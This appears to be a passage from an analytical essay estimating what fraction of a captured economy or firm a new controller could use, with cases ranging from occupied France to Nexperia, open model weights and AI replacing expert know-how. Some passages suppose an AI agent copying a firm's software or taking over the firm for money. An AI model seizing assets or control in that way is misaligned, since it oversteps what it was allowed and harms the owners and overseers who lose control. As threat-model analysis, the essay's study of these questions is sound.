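The political scientist Peter Liberman makes the main opposing argument in *Does Conquest Pay* (1996). He examined the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can make industrial societies collaborate and can profit from them.

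Liberman argued that economic development helps the occupier. A rich country produces more for an occupier to take. Its people mostly buy their food, so an occupier who controls wages and rations can make them work or starve, whereas peasants can feed themselves. Good roads and telephones help the police reach trouble quickly. In response to Van Evera's point about photocopiers, he argued that video cameras, miniature microphones and computerized records are more useful for surveillance than for rebellion.

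To measure the gain, Liberman used the idea of cumulativity, which is how far a conqueror can add a captured economy to his own:

cumulativity = share of the captured economy's output he extracts ÷ share of his own economy's output he mobilizes

Suppose a country devotes 60% of its own output to a war and extracts 30% of the output of a country it has occupied. Cumulativity is the second share divided by the first, or 50%. A willing ally that made the same effort as the conqueror would score 100%. Liberman considered it conservative to value a vassal at half a committed ally, as long as certain conditions held.

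Conquest failed to pay when the occupier cared more about strategic aims than economic returns, when the occupied country was too poor, or when the occupier left too soon to benefit from developing it. It also failed to pay when the occupier was not ruthless enough, which, according to Brooks, was how Liberman explained the poor returns from Belgium in the First World War and from the early months of the Ruhr occupation.

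The estimate leaves out the cost of the war, later sanctions and the reactions of other powers. Liberman accepted that conquest typically loses money once these are included. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of the book, objects that Japan's expansion led to a war with the much stronger United States, and that Soviet control of Eastern Europe prompted its opponents to form NATO. These factors matter to anyone deciding whether to invade, but they don't affect how much of a captured economy keeps working.

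Two of Brooks's objections do affect that. Liberman could study only countries that had been conquered and exploited, and France's weak resistance, which made it easy to defeat in 1940, may also have made it easy to occupy. Britain might have been much harder to exploit. Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, is also his weakest. A study by the RAND research institute estimated that the empire cost up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, nearly two-thirds of it in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked by a report that subsidies to the East European allies had reached $17 billion a year. Liberman argued that the allies' military spending was worth more to Moscow than the subsidies cost, but Brooks doubted that those armies would have been loyal in a war.

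Liberman's argument is therefore strongest for the industrial economies of the first half of the 20th century. France is the largest and one of the best documented.

### Occupied France

Germany looted France in 1940, then found it more productive to charge France 400 million francs a day for the "costs of occupation", far more than the occupation actually cost. It also set an exchange rate that overvalued the German mark by at least half. France's central bank credited the money to a German account, and the Germans spent it on French goods. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes the system in detail.

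French companies could therefore sell to Germany much as they would to any large customer, and their managers, staff and routines mostly stayed in place. The French public paid for these purchases through taxes, government bonds and inflation. The collaborating Vichy government ran the system because it thought direct German rule would be worse.

The table shows the payments that Occhino and colleagues report. Their output figures appear to be in each year's prices, so the last two columns adjust for inflation at 18.2% a year, the average rise in official retail prices.

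| Year | Payments to Germany, billion francs | Payments as % of that year's output | Output, 1939 = 100 | Payments, 1939 output = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% | 82 | 16 |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% | 65 | 24 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% | 59 | 22 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% | 58 | 32 |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% | – | – |

The adjustment is rough, and too unreliable for 1944 because the occupation ended partway through that year. It suggests that by 1943 official output had fallen by about two-fifths and Germany was taking goods worth about a third of what France had produced in 1939. That left the French with about a quarter of their prewar output. Official rations in 1943–44 were 70% of prewar levels for bread, 18% for meat and 31% for fat.

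These figures leave out the black market, which one historian put at an average of 20% of output. Adding that much would raise output in 1943 from 58 to about 70 and lower the German share from 55% to 46%. The table also leaves out looting, which another historian valued at about a third of France's 1938 output.

The fall in output also affects Liberman's measure. If Germany was mobilizing 60% of its own output in 1943, France's cumulativity would be over 90% when the payments are compared with French output that year, but only 54% when compared with prewar output. The lower figure is more useful for estimating how much of an economy's prior value a new controller can use.

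Historians disagree about why output fell so far. Liberman attributed the decline to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance, which would make lost suppliers the main problem. Occhino and colleagues put more weight on people working less. In their model, output stays fairly level if wages can adjust freely and falls sharply if the government holds them down. By 1944 real wages were 40% below their 1939 level, so many people had less reason to work, at least in the legal economy.

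France had also lost roughly 10% of its labour force. By autumn 1943, about 1.4 million French prisoners of war and civilian workers were in Germany. German surveys generally rated their productivity at 80% to 100% of German workers', although racist assumptions probably affected the ratings. Fritz Sauckel, who ran Germany's labour draft, wanted to bring more French workers to Germany. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wanted to keep them in France, because French factories could not produce more while losing their staff. Speer eventually won protection from the draft for workers at selected French plants.

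Occhino and colleagues calculated that all this cost French households the equivalent of about 20% of their consumption every year for twenty years.

| Cause | Loss of consumption per year, over twenty years |
|---|---|
| Occupation payments and other government spending | 16.3% |
| Prisoners of war and drafted workers | 3.1% |
| Wage and price controls | 2.5% |
| Higher taxes | 1.1% |
| Trade and money growth | −1.6% |
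| Total, including interactions | 20.0% |

If households had borne the whole loss in five years, it would have equaled 54% of consumption a year. The later published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008), calls its estimates a lower bound. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports the paper's conclusion that Germany probably took about as much as any victor could without dismantling the defeated country's government.

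Germany got more from some countries than from others. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, but Denmark only about a tenth. They attribute the difference to politics, since Denmark was also an advanced economy. Dutch industrial production boomed early in the occupation because of German orders. In total, money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs.

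The German occupation of France is good evidence that an occupier can use the know-how of people who dislike him. But the Germans mostly wanted things that French farmers and factory workers already knew how to make. Many of the French also expected Germany to win. Until early 1943, investors paid similar prices for Vichy's bonds and for those of the republic it had replaced, and they began to prefer the older bonds only when a German defeat looked possible. People may cooperate much less with a controller they expect to be gone in a year.

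### Oil in Venezuela and beer in Russia

A government can also lose know-how in a company it already owns. In December 2002, managers and staff of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, joined a general strike against President Hugo Chávez. Chávez kept control and dismissed about 18,000 of them, roughly 40% of the workforce, including many engineers and managers.

Venezuela produced about 3 million barrels of oil a day before the strike and only a few hundred thousand at the strike's worst point. Within months of PDVSA dismissing two-fifths of its staff, output was back to about 2.5 million by most outside estimates, and the government claimed more. The wells and pipelines were still there, the remaining employees knew how to run them, and foreign oil-service companies continued to work in the country.

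The long-run record is much worse. Oil output falls unless engineers keep repairing old wells and drilling new ones, and by 2020 Venezuela was producing only about half a million barrels a day. The dismissals can't account for all of that decline. The government also spent money that PDVSA needed for investment and took over foreign companies' projects, and US sanctions later cut the company off from customers and equipment. Some of the dismissed engineers went to work in Colombia, where oil production grew.

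Russia's seizures of foreign subsidiaries since 2023 have mostly involved businesses that could run without their owners. In July 2023, the government took temporary control of the brewer Baltika, which belonged to Denmark's Carlsberg, and of the Russian dairy business of France's Danone. Their staff, factories, customers and most of their ingredients were in Russia. Baltika had started as a Russian company, and its new head had run it before.

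Carlsberg retaliated by ending Baltika's licences to make Carlsberg's international brands. A foreign court could not easily stop a brewery in St Petersburg from copying a recipe, but losing a licence makes exports harder and ends access to the parent's new products. Baltika could still sell beer under its own name, which Russians already knew. The yogurt business relied more on foreign brands and had to rename some products.

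The former owners' losses are a poor measure of how much value survived. When Russia took control of power stations owned by Fortum, a Finnish energy company, Fortum wrote off about €1.7 billion, but the stations could still generate electricity. Sale prices are also a poor measure, because Russia required most departing Western companies to sell at a discount of at least 50%, later raised to 60%. A low price may therefore reflect only the limit on what the seller could ask. Carlsberg and Danone both sold their Russian businesses to Russian buyers in 2024.

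### The split at Nexperia

A dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows what can happen when a company's staff stay but its parts stop working together. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It traditionally made much of its silicon in Europe and sent most of that to China, where other plants cut it up and packaged the chips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

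In September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law to intervene at Nexperia, citing poor governance and risks to Europe's supply of chips. The next month, an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a Nexperia director and put nearly all of Wingtech's votes under independent administration. The government suspended its order in November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

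The Dutch authorities had taken control of Nexperia's headquarters but not of its Chinese plants. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that the Chinese units stopped following instructions in October 2025. Headquarters accused them of refusing to pay for silicon wafers it had delivered and of opening unauthorized bank accounts. Nexperia still owned all or nearly all of the shares in these units but said it had no control over them.

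Headquarters also has advantages, including registered ownership of the patents and trademarks that the whole group uses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November 2026, a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit those rights. But a Dutch patent ruling can't force a plant in Guangdong to package European wafers. A Chinese court has frozen Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, which makes it harder to settle the dispute by dividing the company.

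On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and allowed the officials it had appointed to look for new investors. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials regard the Chinese units as separated from the rest of the group in practice and under Wingtech's control. To replace those units, Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using other manufacturers.

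Nexperia estimates its damages from the split at $2 billion, about 44% of what Wingtech paid for the company. It is suing for that money, so it has a reason to estimate high. Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, but that drop reflects the parent's loss of control and other changes to its business, not Nexperia's chip output. Nexperia says it is still supplying customers.

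The designs, factories and most of the staff survived, but neither side ended up with a working version of the old company. Each has to rebuild what the other kept. For simple chips, that seems possible within a few years, though at considerable expense.

Keeping production going after a seizure would probably be much harder for the most advanced chips, which come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force because an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. He said they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and help diagnosing faults.

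Liu had a reason to make this prediction as strongly as he could, because TSMC is safer if China's leaders believe they would capture nothing useful. His account of how the factories depend on foreign suppliers is plausible, and Nexperia's much simpler supply chain broke down without a war. But captured factories, especially those making older chips, might run for a while on supplies in stock if enough engineers stayed and the fighting had not damaged the equipment.

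### How much a controller can take

Keeping staff matters a great deal, but Nexperia shows that it isn't enough. Its engineers in Europe and packaging workers in China can all come to work without producing a finished chip together. Baltika could do without its foreign parent because it could buy almost everything it needed in Russia. Someone who controlled a whole country would be in a better position than the owner of one factory if the country made most of its own supplies; otherwise, their positions would be similar.

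The result also depends on how long the controller needs the output. Suppose one seized business keeps producing 50% of its former output indefinitely. Another produces 90% in the first year, but its output then falls by 20% a year because the people who could maintain and improve its products have left. The second business is worth far more to a controller who needs only one year's output. Over ten years, however, it produces only about four years' worth of its former output, compared with five for the first. Venezuela's oil industry was closer to the second business, and an observer who measured its output at the end of 2003 would have thought PDVSA could manage well enough without the engineers it had dismissed.

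The controller cannot take all the output that survives, because workers have to eat, machines wear out, and guards and inspectors need to be paid. In 1943, France may still have been producing 58% of its prewar output by the official figures, but Germany received only 32%. Germany could not have taken the rest without starving the workers.

Suppose an economy produced 100 before it was captured and produces 60 now. Its workers need 25 to live on, policing them costs 5, and maintaining its machines and skills costs 15. The controller can extract 30 a year if he lets the machines and skills deteriorate, but only 15 if he wants the output to last. His usable fraction will be smaller still if the output includes goods, such as yogurt, that he can neither use nor sell.

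## What can be copied instead of taken

An occupier has to feed a workforce and guard its factories. Someone who copies a design has to do neither, and the owner can go on using the original. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) describes how the Soviet army stripped Japanese-built plants in Manchuria of their machinery after the Second World War and sent it to the Soviet Union. By 1946, Manchuria's steel industry had lost between half and all of its capacity. In the 1950s, when the two countries were allies, the Soviet Union instead helped China build duplicates of Soviet factories, and the originals kept running.

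### Information and exclusivity

The dental software firm relies on copyright and also keeps its code secret. Only its own engineers can see the code, and clinics use the program over the internet instead of receiving a copy. Copyright would not stop an agent that no court can reach. Secrecy works against anyone who has not seen the code, including such an agent, but the firm cannot restore it after a leak.

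Someone can copy all the information in a program's code without gaining any of the income from it. Suppose 400 clinics each pay a firm $25,000 a year for a scheduling program, $10 million in total, and the firm spends $6 million a year on support and servers. A competitor then offers a copy of the program for $17,500. The firm matches the price and keeps all its customers, but its revenue falls to $7 million and its profit from $4 million to $1 million. The clinics save $3 million a year, the competitor earns nothing, and the program schedules as many appointments as before.

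The lost $3 million was income from exclusivity. An agent that wanted to run dental clinics would not need that income, because the copied program would work just as well. But an agent that wanted money might have a reason to take over the firm instead of copying its code, since a copy that competes with the original lowers the price of both.

### Complementary assets

A copied program is also incomplete. A competitor with nothing but the dental firm's code would still need several other things.

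| What the copy leaves out | When the copier would notice | Where the copier could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | At once | Any supplier |
| Outside services, such as text-message reminders | At once | The same suppliers, if they agree |
| Current appointments | The next morning | Only the clinics |
| Updates | When tax or privacy rules change | Its own engineers |
| Tacit knowledge | At the first unfamiliar fault | The firm's engineers, or months of practice |

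In *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) wanted to explain why innovators often earn little from their inventions while imitators and customers benefit. He argued that when an invention is easy to imitate, much of the profit may go to whoever owns the factories, sales networks and repair services it depends on. Economists call these complementary assets, a term from the same paper. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a restatement of the theory, points out that patents protect inventions less well in practice than in principle.

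One of Teece's examples is the British company EMI, which launched its CT scanner in the US in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and EMI was badly placed to provide either. It lost its lead within six years and left the business after eight.

Some complementary assets are generic, meaning they work with many products, as an ordinary server does. Others are specialized, such as a team of technicians who know one make of scanner. A company copying a product can often buy generic assets within days but may need years to build specialized ones.

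Teece was interested in who profits from an invention, but complementary assets also limit who can use it at all. Someone with the drawings for a scanner but no technicians cannot scan many patients, even if they don't care about profit.

### Steel plants with and without training

The Soviet program in China shows how much difference one complementary asset, trained people, can make. Each of the program's 304 steel plants was supposed to get modern Soviet machinery and blueprints, followed by about three years of training from Soviet experts. Engineers would study mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as production methods, and supervisors would learn planning and quality control.

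Fires, floods and railway accidents delayed the machinery. The experts were late too, partly because they had to learn to operate the new equipment and partly because their translators were still learning Chinese. In July 1960, as relations with China broke down, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts. By then 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and were still using old Chinese equipment.

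Giorcelli and Li compared the three groups over 40 years, using internal reports from China's Steel Association. The plants had been similar in size and output, and their performance had followed similar trends for five years before the transfers. Some plants seem to have missed out because of the delays, not because they were less promising.

| Years after the transfer | Output with machinery only, compared with no transfer | Output with training too, compared with machinery only |
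|---|---|---|
| 2 | No significant difference | +7.9% |
| 7 | +12.0% | – |
| 20 | Effect fading, then no longer significant | +19.1% |
| 40 | No significant difference | +48.7% |

The trained plants did not use significantly more workers, coke or iron, so they were getting more steel from much the same inputs.

Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to duplicate a blast furnace plant in Volgograd, and their different results show what the training changed. The experts trained workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan, and a fire destroyed Taiyuan's furnace before delivery. Clark, a scholar of the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited all three in the early 1960s. Baotou was making high-quality steel. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers were copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping much of what they made. Taiyuan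 was still running on equipment that looked like it came from the 1930s.

The gap widened because machinery becomes obsolete. Plants with trained staff developed new processes and replaced their Soviet machines with better ones, even while China was largely closed to foreign technology. Plants that had received only the machinery did not upgrade any more than plants that had received nothing.

This is an imperfect test of what a copy is worth. The departing experts took documents with them, so a copier with a complete set might have done better than Tangshan. Western countries also embargoed China until at least 1978, which made it hard for the untrained plants to find other teachers. But the trained plants pulled further ahead after China opened to trade, even though the others could then buy Western equipment.

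Know-how is also non-rival, since the Soviet engineers still had theirs after teaching it to the Chinese. But copying it took about three years per plant and required teachers who were willing to come, and China could not make them stay.

### AI models as capital

A trained AI model stores expensive knowledge in a file of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer may spend heavily on chips, data and researchers' pay to find good weights through training, but copying them afterward costs almost nothing.

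Some developers publish their models' weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and of an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on November 4. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to a Hugging Face user's post, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, and would take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection.

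Running the model is harder. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips has enough memory to load it, but Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more for serving customers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot had to pause new K3 subscriptions because it was short of computing power.

The software for running a model also matters. Engineers at vLLM had to make several new features of K3 work together before their program could run the model efficiently. They then gave the result away, so others who downloaded K3 did not have to repeat the work.

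A published model also comes without most of what its developer would use to build the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. Someone with only the weights can use the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much more, which raised its score on an internal test of long coding tasks from 56% to 61%. Someone who had downloaded K3 in July but had no researchers or spare chips could not have made that improvement.

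Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how quickly such a copy falls behind. For each open model, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 more days had passed. The copy could still do everything it could do in November, but the best closed model now scored 368 to its 337. That gap matters to an agent competing with the owners of newer models, but an agent that only needs a fixed job done could use the old copy for years.

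Open models also put pressure on income from exclusivity. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depend on the best AI staying scarce. Nvidia, meanwhile, was expanding its own family of open models, hoping to sell more chips and software. Teece's theory would predict this, since Nvidia owns the complementary asset.

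Model weights are unusually easy for a new controller to use. The steel plants needed trained people, who were hard to replace, whereas a copied model mainly needs chips and electricity, which are tangible and work for anyone who holds them. A controller without researchers would be stuck with an ageing model, but could start using it within days.

### Recording what experts do

AI could make some tacit knowledge copyable, since a model can learn from examples of skilled work even if the workers cannot explain what they do.

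In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an early case at a large business software company. Its support agents answered technical questions from small businesses by chat, and an AI assistant suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by the best agents.

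The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Their data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

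The software assistant seems to have passed on the best agents' methods, and other agents learned some of them. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much know-how the software held. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The assistant therefore made up for at least four months on the job, which is useful but far from a career's worth of expertise. It was based on GPT-3, a model from 2020, so a current model might learn much more from the same chats.

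Newer evidence from China is less encouraging. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with support agents at the online retailer Alibaba. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days. The assistant seems to have improved how agents handled conversations, but not how well they solved problems.

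As in the American study, weaker agents gained most. The best fifth did worse, with lower ratings and more customers contacting support again. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents divided their attention among several chats at once. If so, the best agents' skill included managing their own work, which the assistant had not learned to do.

Know-how is also easy to record in customer support, because the work happens in writing, similar problems come up thousands of times, and the company can see which replies worked. Agents in both studies worked alone, and one agent's performance did not directly affect the others. The results are therefore weak evidence about routines that several people share, such as how the dental firm deals with a server that fails at night. Software could record the messages that staff send each other on such a night, but not what they had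 agreed in person or knew without mentioning.

Recording know-how in software helps a new controller because the software keeps working if the experts leave. This could matter a great deal in customer support even without a change of control, since industry estimates suggest that 60% of agents quit each year. But recording know-how also exposes the firm to copying, because a competitor that once had to hire the best agents to learn their methods might now need only a copy of the file that records them.

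The recording also has to be updated as the product changes. The American assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples, and new faults start with none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even the best agents followed its suggestions more over time, and they warn that later versions may be worse at new problems if experts contribute fewer answers of their own. If the experts leave, the software can still help with old faults, but somebody else has to work out how to fix new ones.

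## Estimating the fraction a new controller could use

Nobody has measured what fraction of a whole economy's value a new controller could use. The evidence comes from single firms, a few occupations and a handful of seizures, so any figure for an economy is partly guesswork. The numbers below are illustrative, and readers can replace any they doubt.

### Adding up the asset classes

The simplest estimate takes each class of asset in turn:

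usable fraction = sum over asset classes of [share of value × relevance × (part that survives + part rebuilt − cost)]

Relevance is the proportion of the class that would serve the controller's goal, from 0 to 1. The cost covers rebuilding and upkeep, such as feeding workers. A controller would rebuild only what is worth more than it costs. Suppose organizational capital is 5% of an economy's value and all of it is relevant. If 10% survives and the controller rebuilds another 60% at a cost equal to 20% of its original value, this class adds 5% × 1 × (0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2), or 2.5%, to the usable fraction.

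The table's shares come from the World Bank's estimates of national wealth, with two rough adjustments that move 5 points from human capital to organizational capital and another 5 from produced capital to software, designs and research. The table leaves out rents and sets relevance to 1 throughout, as if the controller wanted exactly what the economy already made. Each range is a guess at the part that survives or is worth rebuilding, after costs.

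| Asset class | Share of value | Staff cooperate | Staff are coerced | Staff are gone | Staff are gone, controller has its own labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and natural resources | 8% | 0.9–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Buildings, machines, infrastructure | 27% | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Software, designs, research | 5% | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7–0.9 | 0–0.2 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Organizational capital | 5% | 0.7–0.9 | 0.3–0.6 | 0 | 0.1–0.7 |
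| Human capital | 55% | 0.3–0.5 | 0.05–0.3 | 0 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Usable fraction | | 56–72% | 33–56% | 5–18% | 32–85% |

The usable fraction of human capital is low even when staff cooperate, because they consume much of what they produce. The estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 is similar to the share of national output that many rich countries collect in tax. The best check for coerced staff is occupied France, where Germany's takings peaked at about a third of prewar output. That is at the bottom of the range, although it is a share of output and the table covers assets.

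The range for machines without staff is close to what used equipment sells for in liquidation. The range may be too high, because the buyers in those sales had their own workers.

The last column has by far the widest range, 53 points, and human capital accounts for 38 of them. If the controller's own labour costs 90% of what the old staff's work was worth, replacing them gains it very little. If it costs 20%, the controller keeps most of the value. But the controller could have used that labour elsewhere without taking over anything. The assets it captures, in the first three rows, contribute only 26 to 37 points.

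Relevance also depends on whether the staff stay. Houses are useful to a controller whose workers live in them, even if it has no interest in housing. If machines have replaced the workers, the houses are useful mostly as building material. If two-fifths of the physical capital is housing and other buildings that only people need, the values in the last column fall to between 26% and 75%.

### Why the sum is misleading

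The formula treats each class of asset as if it were useful alone. But a factory without anyone who can run it produces nothing, and neither does an engineer without a factory. Economists describe this dependence with a production function, such as the one Bhandari and colleagues use for private firms. A simpler version for a whole economy is:

output = K^0.35 × H^0.65

Here K is physical capital and H is know-how, including people's skills and the routines they share. K and H both start at 1, so output starts at 1.

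If a new controller keeps all the physical capital but loses 80% of the know-how, K is 1 and H is 0.2. Physical capital contributes 1^0.35, which is 1, and know-how contributes 0.2^0.65, which is 0.35. Output is the product of the two, or 35% of its former level. Adding the classes instead would give 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 48%.

Even 35% may be too high, because this function makes it fairly easy to use more of one input in place of the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easy that is. It equals 1 in the function above, and a lower value means that the inputs depend on each other more. At an elasticity of 0.5, the function becomes:

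output = 1 / (0.35/K + 0.65/H)

With H at 0.2, the second term in the brackets is 0.65/0.2, or 3.25. Adding 0.35 gives 3.6, and dividing 1 by 3.6 gives 0.28, so output falls to 28%.

At an elasticity of substitution of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so the scarcer one determines output. If each truck needs one driver and four-fifths of the drivers leave, four-fifths of the trucks stand idle and output falls to 20% of its previous level.

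| Know-how remaining | Adding up | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 74% | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| 20% | 48% | 35% | 28% | 20% |
| 5% | 38% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding up the parts works reasonably well when the controller loses little know-how, but very badly when it loses nearly all of it. With no know-how, the sum still gives 35%, while all three production functions give zero. The 5% to 18% estimate for an economy whose staff have gone therefore makes sense only as the value of scrap, land and fuel that the controller can use elsewhere.

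Nobody knows the right elasticity for a sudden loss of this kind. It is probably lower in the first months, when a plant has to run as its builders designed it, and higher after a few years, when the controller has had time to simplify the work.

### When skill is worth what it costs to replace

A controller that can replace the lost know-how cheaply could recover much of the lost output. Raising H from 0.2 back to 0.6 would raise output from 35% to 72% at an elasticity of 1, or from 28% to 70% at 0.5. Economists have recently begun to model an economy in which this replacement is possible for every kind of work.

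Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance. An economy can keep growing without more of the second kind, but not without more of the first. In his model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, and total output becomes a simple sum when there is no supplementary work:

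output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to do what people do)

A is the output from one more unit of computing power. Before AGI, people and computers depend on each other, as in the production functions above. After AGI, a person adds only as much output as the computing power she saves would produce.

Suppose an accountant earns $50 an hour, and software then becomes able to do an hour of her work with $3 of computing. A new controller could replace her for $3 an hour, so capturing her skill would be worth little, even though the skill itself has not changed. If an economy had 90 units of computing power and its people could do work that would take another 10, losing all the people would reduce output by a tenth. Restrepo contrasts this with the present, when the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

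Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how much depends on the last few tasks. They divide work into small tasks, some of which machines can do and some of which only people can do. Tasks complement each other, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. With an elasticity of 0.5, their formula is:

output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

Here a is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital and L is labour. The formula applies while labour is scarce enough that people do only the tasks machines can't. Once machines can do every task, output is K + L. The table applies both formulas to an economy that starts with 10 units of capital and 1 of labour and then loses workers.

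| Workers remaining | Output if machines can do 90% of tasks | Output if machines can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 69% | 93% |
| 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 0% | 0% | 91% |

A controller whose machines can do nine-tenths of the tasks could lose most of the workers and keep most of the output. If it lost all of them, the remaining tasks would go undone, and output would fall to zero if every task were essential. In reality, the controller could probably drop some of those tasks or find a clumsy way around them, and so keep some output. But the loss would still be severe if the tasks included repairing power stations or making chips.

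*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of replacing a worker depends mainly on whether anyone can measure her work, so it may have little to do with her skill. Pay for measurable tasks falls toward the cost of computing, while work that is hard to measure earns a premium until someone finds a way to measure it. At the dental software firm, the support staff might then be easier to replace than the person who senses which customers are about to leave.

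### What AI has replaced so far

AI companies are a good place to look for evidence because they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. Coding shows the most progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give slightly different shares, but either figure means that AI now writes most of the code Anthropic's programmers used to write.

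AI writes nearly all the code at Anthropic, but that has not made its programmers replaceable to the same degree. The Decoder reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck there, because people still do it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company estimated in August 2026 that its research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. So a project there still takes more than half the time it would have taken without AI. The share of code written by AI is therefore far too high an estimate of how much know-how it has replaced.

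Google DeepMind reported similar figures in October 2026. According to Decrypt, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The following month, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts can be true if AI helps a great deal while people keep directing it. In that case, a new controller without those people would lose their direction of the AI's work.

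#### Judgment about experiments

Some of this direction may be replaceable too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a similar skill, the ability to design experiments and learn from them. Each AI model proposed experiments for eight research problems, and a separate coding program ran them so that the model's own coding ability would not affect the result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. The computing advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert's efficiency.

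Much of this judgment is tacit, so Sherburn's result is the strongest evidence that a controller could replace some tacit knowledge without the people who have it. However, the models did not have to choose the problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests that earlier step by comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers later wrote. The AI proposals fell well short, and were better at identifying the general directions researchers would take than at turning them into specific approaches. Agreement with what people chose is an imperfect standard, though, since a proposal nobody pursued may still have been good.

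#### Matching a human invention

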